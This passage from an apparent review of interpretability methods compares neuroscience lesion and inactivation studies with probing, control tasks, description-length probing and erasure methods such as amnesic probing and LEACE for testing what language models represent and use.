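These monkeys learned to compensate from one trial to the next, which a language model with fixed weights can't do. But backup heads compensate within a single run, so a researcher who disables a component and sees little change can't tell from that result alone whether the model normally uses it.

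### Damage to functions elsewhere

Compensation can hide what an area contributes. Silencing an area can also disrupt a behaviour that does not depend on it.

Otchy, Wolff and colleagues (2015), in *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations*, trained rats to press a lever twice, usually 700 milliseconds apart, for water. Earlier work had shown that rats could still do this after permanent damage to motor cortex. When the researchers injected muscimol into the motor cortex of five trained rats, the rats performed far worse and their paw movements became disorganised, even though the injections affected a much smaller volume than the earlier lesions. The researchers later destroyed motor cortex in one of these rats, and ten days after the lesion it performed as well as before.

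These rats had no chance to practise while they recovered, and their movements returned to their individual form from before the lesion. Both facts count against the usual explanation for such a recovery, which is that the animal relearns the task with what is left of its brain. Otchy and colleagues proposed instead that suddenly silencing a region disturbs other regions, which can do the task by themselves once they have adjusted to losing its input.

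They tested this in zebra finches, whose song circuits are better understood. A region called Nif sends excitatory signals to another, HVC, which controls the timing of the song. The researchers destroyed Nif on both sides of the brain in five birds, which sang normally when they resumed singing two days later. In five other birds, the researchers only silenced Nif with muscimol. These birds typically sang within 20 minutes, but their songs were like the babbling of young birds, or of adults without an HVC.

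To see what happens during the first two days, the researchers recorded from HVC while they destroyed Nif on one side. In four birds, the lesion removed more than 80% of Nif. Activity in HVC fell immediately, and some of the first songs were badly degraded. HVC's resting activity recovered within hours, and the song was back to normal by the second day. HVC's activity during singing also regained its earlier pattern. In a computer model of HVC, letting the neurons readjust their own excitability was enough to produce a similar recovery.

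Otchy and colleagues call an area instructive if it contributes information or computation that the behaviour needs and can't get elsewhere. An area is permissive if the behaviour needs its activity at that moment but none of its information. Newsome and colleagues worried that MT might be merely permissive. The case for an instructive role is stronger for MT than for motor cortex or Nif. With daily practice, monkeys recovered from small MT lesions within a week, but one monkey never fully recovered after researchers destroyed all of MT on one side of its brain.

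An animal's full recovery from a permanent lesion doesn't prove that the destroyed area was idle before. *Methods matter*, a primer on these techniques, gives the example of the frontal eye field and the superior colliculus, which can each trigger eye movements. If researchers permanently destroy either one, the animal has trouble making eye movements only for a while, but if they destroy both, the trouble persists. Each region can compensate for the loss of the other, like the two numbers in Case 3 of the toy network.

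Newer techniques don't remove these difficulties. Optogenetics, which controls genetically modified neurons with light, can silence a small patch of cortex, but *Heterogeneous side effects of cortical inactivation in behaving animals* reports that this also changes activity unevenly across the surrounding network. Stimulation can have similar side effects. In Otchy and colleagues' rats, activating motor cortex with light for only 50 milliseconds also disrupted the lever presses. Karl Deisseroth, a pioneer of optogenetics, was not surprised that temporary and permanent manipulations have different effects. *Brain Manipulation Studies May Produce Spurious Links to Behavior* (Reardon, 2015) reports his view that any manipulation of such a dynamic system may reveal only part of what is happening.

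### The Donkey Kong transistor

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) simulated the MOS 6502, a 3,510-transistor chip used in early home computers. The chip can't heal, learn or readjust after damage. They removed each transistor in turn and checked whether the chip could still start three video games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference to the three games, removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three, and removing any one of the other 385 affected only one or two. By the usual logic of lesion studies, a transistor whose removal stops only Donkey Kong would be specialized for that game.

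The experiment shows that the transistor is necessary for Donkey Kong, but it is wrong to describe the transistor as specialised for that game. Each transistor is part of some simple circuit, such as one that adds numbers, and a game fails without it if starting the game requires that circuit. Testing other games would make a different set of transistors seem specialised.

Recordings from the chip were also a poor guide. Some transistors switched on at rates that depended strongly on the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen, although Jonas and Kording knew that the example transistors they showed had no direct connection with brightness.

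Jonas and Kording acknowledge that brains are noisier, more redundant and more specialised than the chip. They also say that removing single transistors would have been more informative if the chip had been repeating one mathematical operation instead of running a whole game. Their objection applies to behaviours that combine many functions, which include most of those that neuroscientists study.

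Comparing tasks is therefore not enough to show what neurons represent. The MT lesion impaired judgements of motion and spared judgements of gratings, but removing a Donkey Kong transistor also stops Donkey Kong and spares Space Invaders. Salzman, Britten and Newsome's experiment is stronger evidence because it tested a specific prediction about what the neurons represent. If MT neurons carry a direction that the monkey uses, then stimulating a cluster that prefers one direction should bias the monkey's judgements toward that direction, and the experiment found this bias.

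### Intersection information

Researchers can't practically stimulate every candidate signal, so they need to know which ones are worth testing. Panzeri, Harvey and colleagues (2017), in *Cracking the Neural Code for Sensory Perception*, propose looking for intersection information, the part of a neural signal that both carries information about the stimulus and informs the choice. A signal can predict both the stimulus and the choice without carrying any intersection information.

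Suppose an animal sees a green or a blue light and should go left for green and right for blue. Two of its neurons fire r₁ and r₂ spikes. Blue usually evokes more spikes in total, so an experimenter can guess the colour from the sum, r₁ + r₂. The rest of the brain responds only to the difference, r₁ − r₂, which is unrelated to the colour. So the two neurons predict the colour and influence the animal's choice, but their information about the colour doesn't affect that choice.

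The animal may still do well if another signal also tells it the colour. Suppose it is right on 80% of trials, and the experimenter's guess from the sum is also right on 80%. These two figures don't reveal whether the animal uses the sum. To find out, one has to check whether the two are right on the same trials. Out of 100 trials, one would expect:

| | Both right | Only the decoder right | Only the animal right | Both wrong |
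|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal ignores the sum | 64 | 16 | 16 | 4 |
| Animal relies entirely on the sum | 80 | 0 | 0 | 20 |

The first row assumes that the decoder's errors are unrelated to the animal's, so both are right on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of trials. In the second row, whenever the sum leads the decoder to the wrong answer, it leads the animal there too. The simplest measure of intersection information is the share of trials on which both are right, 0.64 in the first row and 0.80 in the second, compared with the 0.64 expected by chance. Pica, Piasini and Safaai (2017) developed an information-theoretic version in *Quantifying how much sensory information in a neural code is relevant*. *MINT*, a software toolbox, computes such a measure from the joint probabilities of stimulus, activity and choice.

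This goes further than Williams and colleagues' comparison of correct and incorrect trials, but it is still a correlation. A neuron that copied the sum, errors included, would also score 0.80 even if nothing else in the brain used its activity. To rule this out, Panzeri and colleagues would set the neuron's activity directly, independently of everything else in the brain, and test whether the animal chooses according to the colour a decoder would read from that activity.

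Panzeri and colleagues argue that intervention alone isn't enough either. Researchers can train animals to report artificial patterns of activity, which shows what the brain can read but not what it reads when the animal looks at a real stimulus. If an imposed pattern rarely occurs naturally, a strong response to it will exaggerate its importance. They therefore recommend weighting the results by how often each pattern occurs during the task.

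O'Connor and colleagues (2013) combined decoding with stimulation in mice that used their whiskers to locate a pole. Both the rate and the timing of spikes in the touch-processing cortex predicted where the pole was and what the mouse would do. When the researchers used light to make these neurons fire as if a whisker had touched a pole, the mice often reported a pole that wasn't there. The illusion was no more effective when the timing of the spikes matched the movement of the whiskers. The mice therefore seem to have relied on the rate, even though the timing was also decodable and correlated with their choices.

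A negative result of this kind can occur because the intervention doesn't imitate the natural signal precisely enough. In rats that distinguished textures with their whiskers, Zuo and colleagues (2015) found that spike timing carried more intersection information than spike count, and that neighbouring neurons differed in their timing. Panzeri and colleagues warn that activating all these neurons at once with light would erase those differences. The experiment could then give a negative result even if the rats used timing.

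### From decoding to a claim about use

Panzeri and colleagues recommend using statistics to generate hypotheses about what the brain uses and interventions to test them. Together with the lessons about compensation and side effects, this gives a checklist for anyone who wants to argue that a decodable signal is used:

1. **Decode the property on new trials.** This shows which signals could be doing the work, and how good they are compared with the animal's own performance.
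2. **Link the signal to behaviour trial by trial.** The stimulus should be the same across the trials being compared, because otherwise any signal that follows the stimulus will also seem to predict the choice.
3. **Perturb the signal and predict the error.** The prediction should follow from what the signal is supposed to represent. One can also check what happens to the correlations. *Distinct sources of decision-related signals in visual cortex* compares choice probability before and after local silencing in four macaques, to separate the causal part of the signal from the rest.
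4. **Control for side effects and compensation.** Katz and colleagues ran sessions with salt water instead of the drug. They also moved the motion stimulus out of the region that the silenced part of MT serves, and performance recovered. Otchy and colleagues injected muscimol just above Nif, closer to HVC, and the song did not change, so the drug had not simply leaked into HVC. To catch compensation, researchers have to measure behaviour from the first trials onwards, since an average over a whole session can hide an effect that fades within a few hundred trials.

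## How can one tell whether a probe reports the model or its own learning?

A probe learns from labelled examples, so a high score may reflect what the probe learned rather than anything the model worked out. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) points out, for example, that a part-of-speech probe could learn that the vector for "walk" goes with the label "verb". Such a probe would score well even if the activations identified only the words and contained nothing about grammar.

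Testing on new sentences doesn't reveal whether a probe has learned the task itself, because new sentences consist mostly of words the probe saw in training. The risk that it has done so grows with the power of the probe, as neuroscientists had warned about nonlinear decoders. Many researchers were nevertheless using probes with several layers around 2019.

### Random labels

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe can memorise. They used ELMo, a language model from 2018, and sentences in which each word was labelled with one of 45 part-of-speech tags. For their control task, they assigned each distinct word a random tag and used it for every occurrence of that word, so "run" might be labelled an adjective in every sentence. ELMo can't have learned these labels, so a probe can predict them only by identifying each word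 and memorising its tag.

They then trained the same kind of probe on the real tags and on the random ones. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random tags:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

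For the linear probe, selectivity is 97.2 − 71.2 = 26.0 points. Adding a hidden layer of 1,000 units, which lets the probe combine features nonlinearly, raises accuracy by 0.1 points on the real tags but 21.6 on the random ones, so selectivity falls to 97.3 − 92.8 = 4.5. Shrinking the hidden layer to 10 units restores much of the selectivity while barely reducing accuracy. Dropout, which switches off random units during training and was the most popular way to constrain a probe, did not improve selectivity on these tags.

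Low selectivity means that the probe could have come close to its score by memorising, so the score is weak evidence about ELMo, even though the probe may not have memorised the real tags.

The score on random tags also depends on the activations. The linear probe reached 97.2% on ELMo's first layer and 96.6% on its second, so the first layer seems to encode part of speech slightly better. But selectivity was 26.0 on the first layer and 31.4 on the second. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the word's identity is harder to read from the second layer, so the probe relies more on grammatical information there. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), the prompt-based probe scored 74.48% on random tags, which made it look like the least selective probe in the comparison, although another experiment had pointed to the opposite. The paper therefore questions the assumption that the probe alone is responsible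 for accuracy on random tags. In *Understanding Language Models Through Discovery and by Design*, Hewitt (2024) now calls the control task "a bit of a kludge", but still holds that simple probes have much less of a problem than complex ones.

Researchers have since adapted the idea to other shortcuts. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predicted whether patching in a state from a model's written reasoning would succeed. Patches from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting a state's position. One control shuffled the real labels among states at the same position. A probe that relied only on position would do equally well on the shuffled labels, but all 50 probes at the layers under study did better on the real ones. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the probes for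 Llama 3.1 8B had an average advantage of 0.284, and those for Qwen 2.5 7B had one of 0.263.

High selectivity is evidence that a probe hasn't just memorised its labels, but the probe may still rely on a property correlated with the one it was trained to predict. In Case 2 of the toy network, a probe for Z scores 90% by reading A. On random labels it would score about 50%, so its selectivity would be about 40 points even though the network tracks only A. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, therefore goes too far when it treats high selectivity as a sign that the activations genuinely encode the probed property.

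### Counting bits

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) proposed measuring how much effort a probe needs to reach its accuracy. Suppose Alice has the activations and their labels, Bob has only the activations, and Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. If they share a probe that gives the correct label a probability of p, sending that label takes −log₂ p bits, which is 1 bit when p is 0.5 and about 0.15 bits when p is 0.9. But Bob doesn't start with a trained probe, so the total, called the description length, must also include the bits needed to give him one.

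One way to count the bits needed is to send the labels in batches. Alice sends the first 0.1% without a probe, which takes log₂ 45, or about 5.5, bits per label if there are 45 tags. Alice and Bob then train identical probes on those labels, use them to compress the next batch, and retrain on everything sent so far. If the labels follow a simple pattern, the probe learns it early and later batches take few bits. Random tags keep taking many bits for longer, because no probe can predict the tag of a word that hasn't come up yet.

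Voita and Titov applied this to ELMo with a probe that had two hidden layers of 1,000 units:

| Activations | Accuracy on real / random tags | Description length of real / random tags (kilobits) |
|---|---|---|
| Word vectors without context | 93.7% / 96.3% | 173 / 302 |
| ELMo's first layer | 97.5% / 91.9% | 96 / 515 |

On the word vectors, the probe predicted the random tags more accurately than the real ones, which gives a selectivity of −2.6. This is possible because a random tag depends only on the word, while a real one can depend on context ("love" may be a noun or a verb). The random tags still had a far longer description length, measured in bits. Across ten probe sizes, the random tags had higher accuracy on the word vectors in eight cases and a shorter description length in none. A second method, which directly counts the bits needed for the probe's weights, led to the same conclusions.

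Description length therefore removes much of the need to tune a probe by hand. But *Conditional probing* notes that researchers still have to choose which family of probes to train.

### What to compare the score with

A probe can score almost as well on an untrained network as on a trained one. Hewitt and Liang passed ELMo's word vectors through a network with random weights, and a linear probe on the output scored 96.3%, 0.3 points less than on ELMo's trained second layer. A probe with a hidden layer scored slightly higher on the untrained network, at 97.1% against 97.0%. The linear probe's selectivity differed more, at 20.6 on the untrained network and 31.4 on ELMo's second layer.

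A random network can do this well because it mixes information from neighbouring words into each position, which gives the probe context. In separate experiments, Voita and Titov found that the part-of-speech labels took 462 kilobits to encode given the word vectors, 294 given the output of random layers and 192 given ELMo's trained first layer. Mixing alone therefore accounted for 168 of the 270 kilobits saved. If a probe does better with a network's activations than with word vectors, that may show only that the network mixes information across words. The relevant comparison for what training added is with random weights.

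Word vectors still help measure how much of a property comes from the word itself, but subtracting the score of a probe on word vectors from the score of a probe on a layer can mislead. Suppose the word determines the part of speech for 90% of tokens, and a layer encodes the answer only for the other 10%. The probe on the layer will score far below the probe on the word vectors, so the layer seems to contribute nothing. *Conditional probing* avoids this by giving one probe both the word vector and the activation, and a second probe only the word vector. In the example, the first probe can reach 100%, and its improvement over the second is the layer's contribution.

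In RoBERTa, a 2019 model, conditional probing showed that part-of-speech information that depends on context persists into deeper layers, and only the information available from the word vectors fades. Simple subtraction had suggested that part-of-speech information in general fades in the later layers.

A researcher can also keep whole types of example out of the training data. For example, one might train a truth probe on sentences of the form "X is the capital of Y" and test it on sentences of a different form. A probe that had learned a quirk of the first form would then fail. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* did something similar with short word sequences, putting different sequences in the training and test sets. Its control probes, trained on random labels, then did worse than always guessing the average, because memorized labels didn't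 help with new sequences.

Testing a probe on held-out words is especially useful for properties that the word alone determines, such as how many times it contains a given letter. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) argues that control tasks don't suit these properties. The real task, like a control task, gives each word one fixed label, so a probe that is bad at learning such labels would do badly on both.

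### Does an activation contain anything that the input does not?

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) rejects the assumption behind all these precautions, that a probe which learns the task has failed to measure the model. The paper treats learning the task and finding the information as the same thing. It argues that if a probe is meant to estimate how much information an activation carries about a property, the most accurate probe is the best one, however complex it is, because any weaker probe underestimates the amount.

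They then used the data-processing inequality to show that the true amount is no mystery. For a property T, a sentence S and anything computed from the sentence, f(S):

I(T; S) ≥ I(T; f(S))

Processing a sentence S can lose information about T but can't add any, because anyone who has S can compute f(S) from it.

A model computes its activations R from the sentence S, so R cannot contain more information about a linguistic property T than S does, or I(T; R) ≤ I(T; S). If every sentence produces different activations, one can in principle recover the sentence from them, so R cannot contain less information either, and I(T; R) = I(T; S). A perfect probe would then give the same answer for the activations as for the raw text, so one would learn something about language from it but nothing about the model.

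In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) later proved the premise that different inputs to a transformer language model produce different activations. They found no exceptions in billions of tests on six models and built an algorithm that reconstructs the exact input text. However, *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) explains that the result holds "almost surely" for weights that start out random, and that real models store numbers with finite precision. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) also notes that in a model that reads from left to right, an activation depends only on the text up to its position. Even with these limits, measuring the total information in a model's activations is unlikely to reveal much about the model.

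Pimentel and colleagues' own experiments show why the total amount of information is not all that matters. They compared multilingual BERT, which takes context into account, with context-independent fastText word vectors. In English, part of speech has an uncertainty of 3.61 bits. Their probes reduced it to 0.39 bits with fastText and 0.23 with BERT, so BERT's gain over fastText was 0.16 bits. But in six of the eleven languages the estimated gain was zero or negative, and in Turkish it was −0.13 bits. The true gain can't be negative, because BERT's activations determine which word the model is reading. The probes had failed to learn from limited data how to extract information that was there.

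Pimentel and colleagues concluded that the field should work on defining ease of extraction. *Conditional probing* replied that estimating mutual information is not the goal of probing. An encrypted document carries as much information about its topic as the original, but a reader without the key can't use it. A language model does something like decryption when it makes the grammar of a sentence easy to extract, and a probe of limited power can detect that change. V-information measures the change by counting only the information that a chosen family of probes can extract.

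I find no flaw in the inequality, and the reply doesn't need one.

### Easy for whom?

The reply justifies weak probes, but it supports a conclusion about the model's processing only if what is easy for the probe to read is also easy for the model's later layers to read. In *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2022) proposed giving the probe exactly the same form as the model component that would have to read the information. They chose the attention head because it is the only transformer component with access to several words at once, and trained a probe of that form to recover a sentence's syntax tree, which records which word depends on which.

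The syntax tree of an average English sentence contains an estimated 31.2 bits of information. One probe extracted up to 28.0 of these bits, or 90%, from BERT, but could not do the same with an untrained network. A more constrained probe extracted only 23 bits from BERT. So a probe can also be too weak, making information look less accessible than it is to the model.

Pimentel and colleagues then examined BERT's own attention heads. None produced attention weights that closely resembled a syntax tree. Each head may use only part of the tree, and they leave open whether BERT uses the information. Their result shows that an attention head could extract the syntax if training had given it the right weights. If a probe can easily extract information, that is therefore a reason to suspect that the model uses it, and a better reason when the probe has the same form as a real component of the model.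 But the model's own weights may extract something else.

### Predicting the activation from the features

Even a well-controlled probe doesn't show how much a property contributes to an activation, or whether the probe succeeds because of a correlated property. *Beyond Decodability* addresses both problems with an encoding probe, similar to encoding models in neuroscience. It reverses the usual direction and predicts activations from a list of features. Researchers remove one feature at a time and measure how much less of the variation in activations the probe explains.

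Case 2 of the toy network shows how this separates correlated features. The number a equals A, and Z agrees with A on 90% of inputs. An encoding probe that receives both A and Z predicts a perfectly, and it still does without Z. If A is removed instead, the probe has only Z, whose correlation with a is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, so it explains 0.8² = 64% of the variance in a and leaves 36% unexplained. The comparison correctly identifies A as the property that a encodes.

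The main example in *Beyond Decodability* is wav2vec2, a speech model. Decoding probes identified the speaker with 94.5% accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3%, each at its best layer and with every class counting equally. The two tasks have different labels and levels of difficulty, so their scores aren't comparable and don't show that who is speaking matters more to the model than what is said. When the paper predicted the activations instead, removing the features that describe speech sounds worsened the predictions more than removing the speaker's identity did.

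The difference was starker in a version of the model trained further to recognise speakers. Decoding probes could still identify speech sounds from its top layers better than chance, but the sounds added almost nothing when predicting the activations. Those predictions depended almost entirely on the speaker.

The same method tests whether grammar is decodable only because particular words tend to have particular grammatical roles. In BERT and the speech models, removing the grammatical features made the encoding probe's predictions worse even when it still had word vectors, so grammar contributed something that those vectors did not.

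An encoding probe can separate only the features that researchers include, and here it captures only linear relationships. It also tends to favour features described by more numbers. When the researchers compressed the word vectors from 100 numbers to 25, the vectors' measured contribution to wav2vec2's activations fell on average to about 57% of its original value. Comparing the same feature across models is therefore safer than ranking different features within one model.

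A large contribution to an activation still doesn't mean that the model uses the feature. In Case 1 of the toy network, b accounts for half of the variance in the activation, so an encoding probe will correctly show that Z contributes to the activation, even though the output never depends on b. Detecting that b is unused requires an intervention, and few researchers carry one out. *The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026) reviewed 337 studies of what transformers know about syntax and found that only 19% used interventional methods.

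## How can one test whether a language model uses what was decoded?

Harding sets out three criteria for saying that a model's activations represent a property, such as a word's part of speech:

- **Information:** the activations carry information about the property.
- **Use:** the model uses that information to perform its task.
- **Misrepresentation:** an activation can, at least in principle, get the property wrong.

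A probe can establish Information, but the other two criteria require an intervention. To test for Use, the researcher applies the removal test described earlier, erasing the information and checking whether the output gets worse. To test for Misrepresentation, the researcher corrects a mistaken activation and checks whether the error goes away.

In a hypothetical example of a correction, Google's language model BERT classifies sentences as grammatical or ungrammatical. It wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suspects that the activation represents "waltzes" as a verb. The researcher changes the activation until probes classify the word as a noun, then runs the rest of the model. If BERT now gives the sentence a higher probability of being grammatical, the activation had misrepresented the word. Otherwise, the error has some other source.

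One way to make the change is to adjust the numbers in the activation, step by step, to raise the probability that a probe assigns to "noun". The same procedure removes the information if the target is equal probability for every part of speech.

Both interventions must leave other properties unchanged. Suppose BERT must fill the gap in "The man with the children ___ at us", where "waves" is right and "wave" is wrong. If erasing information about the nouns' number makes BERT give the two verbs about equal probability, BERT seems to have used number. But the erasure may also have scrambled the information about which noun is the subject. Harding therefore requires that probes for other properties give nearly the same predictions before and after the change. Researchers can't check every property, but they can check the ones that appear in rival explanations.

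### Why information is not enough

On a purely informational view, a state represents whatever it carries information about. This makes representation far too common, because almost everything correlates with something else. It also makes representation symmetrical, since fire carries as much information about smoke as smoke does about fire.

Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, argues that a state represents a feature if it carries information about the feature, the system can exploit that information, doing so enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state is part of the mechanism that produces this behaviour. For example, a map of Toronto carries information about the streets and about the ink at the factory that printed it. Someone who navigates by the map does nothing related to the ink, so for that person the map represents only the streets. Someone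 who soaks up spilled milk with the map uses the paper but none of the map's information.

Yetman argues that language models do have representations in this sense, and that memorised text and table look-up can't explain all of their behaviour. The argument leaves open whether the models have beliefs or understand anything.

Yetman and Harding disagree about information that a system uses badly. Someone who always holds a map upside down will reliably get lost, but Yetman still counts this as using the map. Under Harding's test, information is used only if removing it makes the output worse, and this person might do better without the map. A safer test therefore measures both how much the output changes and whether it gets worse.

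### Projecting a property out

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested for use by erasing linguistic properties from BERT. They trained a linear probe for a property and removed the direction it relied on. For a probe with a single weight vector w, the new activation is

h′ = h − (w·h / w·w) w

Subtracting the part of the activation h that lies along the probe's weight vector w makes the probe's weighted sum 0 for every input. Another probe may still find the property along a different direction, so the researchers trained a new probe on the altered activations, removed its direction too, and repeated this until a linear probe barely outperformed always guessing the most common label.

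Removing any direction might damage the model, whatever that direction encodes, so Elazar and colleagues also removed the same number of random directions as a control. They did both removals on BERT's last layer and measured how often BERT still predicted the right word. With nothing removed, BERT was right 94% of the time, because in this experiment the word was visible in the input.

| Property | Directions removed | Probe accuracy | Word accuracy without the property | Word accuracy without random directions |
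|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 738 | 76.0% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 585 | 89.5% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 264 | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of named entity | 133 | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 22 | 83.1% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

The main result is in the last two rows. A probe correctly identified whether a word started a phrase 85% of the time, against 59% for guessing, yet erasing this information did not hurt BERT's predictions. The probabilities BERT gave to the possible words at each position also barely changed, so it wasn't simply using the information badly. Across the six properties, probe accuracy did not correlate with how much erasing the property hurt predictions.

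Part of speech clearly passes the test. The evidence for grammatical relations is much weaker than the fall from 94% to 7% makes it look, because removing 738 random directions from BERT's 768-dimensional activations caused nearly as large a fall.

Copying a visible word is also an easy task. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word, as in BERT's training, BERT predicted it correctly about 57% of the time. Erasing information about where phrases start or end now lowered accuracy by 0.8 and 1.5 points respectively, compared with 0.3 and 0.4 for erasing random directions, so BERT may make slight use of phrase boundaries when it has to work out the word from context. Erasing information about grammatical relations reduced accuracy to 4.7%, but so did erasing random directions.

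After the part-of-speech erasure, BERT replaced "and", "of" and "a" with words like "rotate", "say" and "final". In 12,700 places where the right answer was a determiner, a conjunction or a punctuation mark, it predicted a noun or verb 3,982 times, up from 200 before the erasure. One would expect these errors from a model that could no longer use part-of-speech information, whereas general damage could have produced any kind of error.

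### Erasing with a smaller cut

Removing hundreds of directions to erase one property can change the activations more than necessary. *LEACE* (2023) introduced a method that prevents linear probes from predicting the property while changing the activations as little as possible on average. It relies on a theorem that linear probes can do no better than a constant guess if and only if every class has the same average activation.

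One half of the theorem is easy to show. A linear probe's average score for the nouns equals its score for the average noun, so with the usual convex loss functions, its average loss on the nouns can't be lower than its loss on the average noun. If the average noun and the average verb are the same point, the probe can't do better than one that ignores its input.

The eraser therefore only has to make the averages coincide. Its formula is

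r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

μ is the average activation. W rescales the centred activations so that they vary equally in all directions, P keeps only the part that correlates with the property, and W⁺ reverses the rescaling. The method subtracts the result from x. With 18 part-of-speech tags, LEACE removed 17 dimensions from BERT, while 20 rounds of the older method removed 360 and still left some information that a linear probe could detect.

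The two methods also gave different results for where BERT uses part of speech. Erasing it with the older method did the most damage at layer 6, but with LEACE the damage was mild until layer 8 and peaked at layer 11. *LEACE* attributes the difference to the hundreds of extra dimensions the older method removes. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) still uses LEACE as its main erasure method.

### Properties that disappear together

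Removing even a small part of the activations can remove the wrong property. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, proved that a probe may rely on a correlated property even when the intended property would be enough for perfect accuracy. This happens when the correlated property helps separate the hardest examples, those closest to the probe's boundary. Using it widens the gap between the classes, and the probe is trained to widen that gap.

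Consider a classifier that predicts people's profession from an activation (m, p), where m encodes profession and p encodes gender. The classifier looks only at the sign of m. A perfect gender probe would have the weights (0, 1), but profession correlates with gender in the training data, and the probe learns (0.6, 0.8) instead. Take two people with the same profession:

- The activation (1, 2) becomes (−0.32, 0.24) after the projection.
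- The activation (1, −2) becomes (1.6, −1.2).

The first person's m has changed sign, so the classifier now gets the profession wrong. A researcher would conclude that the classifier had been using gender, although it ignored gender before the erasure. The erasure has also mixed gender into m, so the classifier's answers now depend on gender. In experiments by Kumar and colleagues, the projection method removed more of the information the task needed as the correlation grew, until the classifier was guessing at random.

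LEACE doesn't train a probe that could learn the wrong weights, but erasing one property can still alter others correlated with it. Suppose an activation consists of two numbers, A and Z, each +1 or −1, which agree on 90% of inputs. To erase Z, LEACE has to make the average of the first number the same whether Z is +1 or −1, so it replaces A with A − 0.8Z. When the two agree, this shrinks the first number from ±1 to ±0.2. On those inputs, a model that used only A would still get the right sign, but a much weaker signal.

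Elazar and colleagues tried to check for this problem by attaching the erased label to the altered activation as extra numbers and retraining the output layer. With 12 part-of-speech tags, BERT's performance recovered completely. But this check is least reliable when two properties are closely correlated. If the erasure had destroyed A, and A was all the model had used, adding Z back would still let the retrained layer reach 90%. When no intervention can separate two properties, Harding is prepared to say that it is indeterminate which of them the activation represents.

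An eraser can also remove too little. Suppose a number in the activation is always 0 for nouns, and is +1 or −1 equally often for verbs. Both averages are 0, so LEACE leaves the number unchanged. But a classifier that squares the number can tell nouns from verbs perfectly, and the nonlinear layers of a language model could do the equivalent. So if erasing a property doesn't change the model's output, the model may still be using a nonlinear form of it. *LEACE* conjectures that no practical method can remove every nonlinear trace without destroying other information, unless one knows in detail how the data arose.

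### Repair within a single run

A language model may compensate for an intervention before it has finished predicting one word. Backup heads can take over when researchers disable another head, and later layers can make an erased property readable again. Elazar and colleagues erased part of speech from one BERT layer at a time and trained new probes on the layers after it. When they erased it from one of the first seven layers, with the input words unmasked, the later probes lost only 6 to 13 points of accuracy. Erasing it from higher layers lowered accuracy by 17 to 46 points. A small effect on the output may therefore mean that the model restored what the researcher had removed.

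*LEACE* countered this by erasing part of speech at every layer in turn, fitting each eraser to activations that the previous ones had already altered. This table gives the prediction error in bits per byte of text, so lower is better:

| Model | No intervention | Random directions erased | Part of speech erased | Word frequencies only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 2.90 |
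| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 2.66 |

*LEACE* takes this as strong evidence that the models rely heavily on part of speech. The random control does show that not every erasure of this size is as harmful. But after the erasure, Pythia 12B predicted text worse than a method that uses only how common each token is. A model that had lost only part-of-speech information should still be able to do at least that well, so at least some of the damage probably has another cause.

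One possible cause is that the erasure produces activations the model never has on real text. Harding warns that later layers may respond strangely to such activations, and that the effect may grow with each layer. One remedy is to convert each later layer's activation directly into a next-word prediction, which shows an intervention's effect before the remaining layers amplify or correct it.

The same concern applies to adding information. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) describes how Anthropic amplified a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet. The model then named the bridge when asked for the highest-calorie food at McDonald's. The feature can influence the output, but it may have effects when amplified that it doesn't have at its normal strength.

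### Swapping in a state from another input

Researchers can avoid some of these artificial values by patching in an activation from another input. An interchange intervention uses such a patch to test a specific hypothesis about the algorithm the model follows. If the hypothesis is right, replacing one of the algorithm's intermediate results with the one from another input should change the output exactly as the algorithm predicts. Atticus Geiger and colleagues developed this approach into a theory called causal abstraction. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) explains and criticises the theory.

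One of their test tasks has four items as input. The answer is yes if the two pairs have the same status, meaning that both pairs match or neither does. The hypothesis is that the network first compares the left pair, then the right pair, and then compares the two results. To test it, one runs the network on a recipient input and replaces the state that supposedly holds the left comparison with the state from a donor input:

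| Run | Left pair | Right pair | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient: A A B C | match | no match | no |
| Donor: D E F F | no match | match | no |
| Recipient with the donor's left comparison | no match | no match | yes |

The algorithm predicts that the patched network will answer yes, although the network answers no to both original inputs. The patch therefore can't produce a yes simply by copying the donor's answer.

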